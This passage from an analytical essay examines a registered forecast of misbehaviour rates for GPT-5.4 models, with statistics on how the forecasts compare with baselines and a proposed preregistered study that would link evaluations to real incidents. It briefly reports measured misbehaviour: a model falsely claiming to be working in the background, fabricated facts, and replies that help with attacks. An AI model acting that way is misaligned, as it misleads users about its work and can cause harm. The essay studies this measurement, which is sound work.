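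Selecting cases by how much the real rate changed also affects the comparison with the previous-rate baseline. The replay forecasts were closer than the baseline to the real rate in eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Much of this difference follows from how the groups are defined. The baseline forecasts no change, so it is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category of the first group and by less than that in every category of the second. A fairly noisy forecast could therefore beat the baseline often in the first group and rarely in the second, even if it were equally accurate in both.

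A fairer way to choose a subset is to use only what the developer knows in advance. By the paper's rounded figures, the replays predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. The replays got the direction right in ten of those 12, and Challenging Prompts in six. Excluding extremism, the replays were right in eight of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in six. So the replays may well be a useful warning when they predict a large change, but this count was also made after the fact and covers few cases.

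Challenging Prompts covers nine of the categories. Comparing the system card's estimates for GPT-5.4 with its figures for GPT-5.2 gives the right direction of change in four of the nine, and in one of the four where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The forecasts as revised in April got the direction right in seven of the nine and in all four with the larger changes. Part of the gap comes from the card's figures for GPT-5.2, some of which the paper later revised. With the paper's figures, the card's estimates get the direction right in six of the nine and three of the four.

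### What a misbehaviour forecast can't settle

The study covers one family of models from one developer. It leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and use through other companies' software. Many incidents might come from those uses. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, which probably excludes the most serious failures.

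The outcome is a misbehaviour rate, which doesn't measure how many of the flagged replies hurt anyone. A model that falsely claims to be working in the background may only waste a user's time. The scoring rule gives fabricated facts the most weight, but one reply that helps with an attack could do more damage than all the fabricated facts together. Shared grading errors can also make the forecasts and outcomes agree too closely, as in the WildChat comparisons.

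The study provides a worked example of a registered forecast on AI models. It doesn't test Freedman's paradox, because nobody chose a forecast for its p-value. A reader who saw only the April result against Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006) would think the evidence much stronger than it turned out to be.

### A registered study of evaluations and incidents

A study that could show whether an evaluation predicts harm would start with unrestricted exploration of models that are already in use. The results would count as exploratory however carefully the researcher planned the analysis, because the incidents have already been in the news. Mertens and Krypotos take the strict view that analysing even one relevant variable beforehand makes a study exploratory. The researcher would then register a plan for models that have not yet come out:

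| Item | Example of a registered choice |
|---|---|
| Models | Every general-purpose chat model that six named developers release in the next three years |
| Evaluation | One evaluation, with its prompts, its scorer's version and a deadline for testing each model |
| Harm | Incidents in a named database within 12 months of release, which two reviewers trace to the model without seeing its score |
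| Counting | Each distinct failure counts once, with a written rule for what makes it distinct |
| Use | Monthly users from a named source, with a rule for models that have no published figure |
| Baselines | Number of users, release date, general capability, and the incident rate of the developer's previous model |
| Test | Average loss of the forecasts compared with the best baseline, with each developer's models kept together |
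| Awkward cases | Written rules for tied scores, perfect scores, and models withdrawn early |

The number of models the study needs depends largely on how many evaluations are registered. If an evaluation has a true correlation of 0.5 with incidents per user, a researcher who registers only that evaluation needs about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction, the number rises to about 42 for five evaluations and 61 for 60. If the true correlation is 0.3, the three numbers are about 85, 125 and 185. Exploration helps mainly by shortening the list of evaluations before the expensive part of the study begins.

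The number of developers also matters. A researcher could use the same kind of test as OpenAI, flipping the signs of all of one developer's models together to allow for their similarity. With four developers, there are only 16 combinations of signs, so the p-value could never fall below 0.06, however good the evaluation was. With six, there are 64, and the minimum is about 0.016.

An evaluation that beats a baseline forecast of no change may only be tracking popularity or the passage of time, so a regulator would want it to beat forecasts that already use the number of users and the release date, by a margin stated in advance. OpenAI's results suggest that even a forecast of no change can be hard to beat when successive models behave alike.

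The replay estimates in the system card describe the model without the other safeguards around it, but incidents happen with those safeguards in place. If a developer responds to a worrying score by adding safeguards, the model may cause few incidents, and the evaluation will look like a poor predictor because the developer acted on it. The plan should record each model's safeguards at release and say how the analysis will allow for them.

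OpenAI's experience also suggests that the researcher should register each forecast before the public gets the model, and score the original alongside any later version. An outside group should hold the incident counts until the forecasts are final. A second person should check the baseline figures against their source before registration, because one wrong number changed OpenAI's primary result from 0.66 to 0.20.
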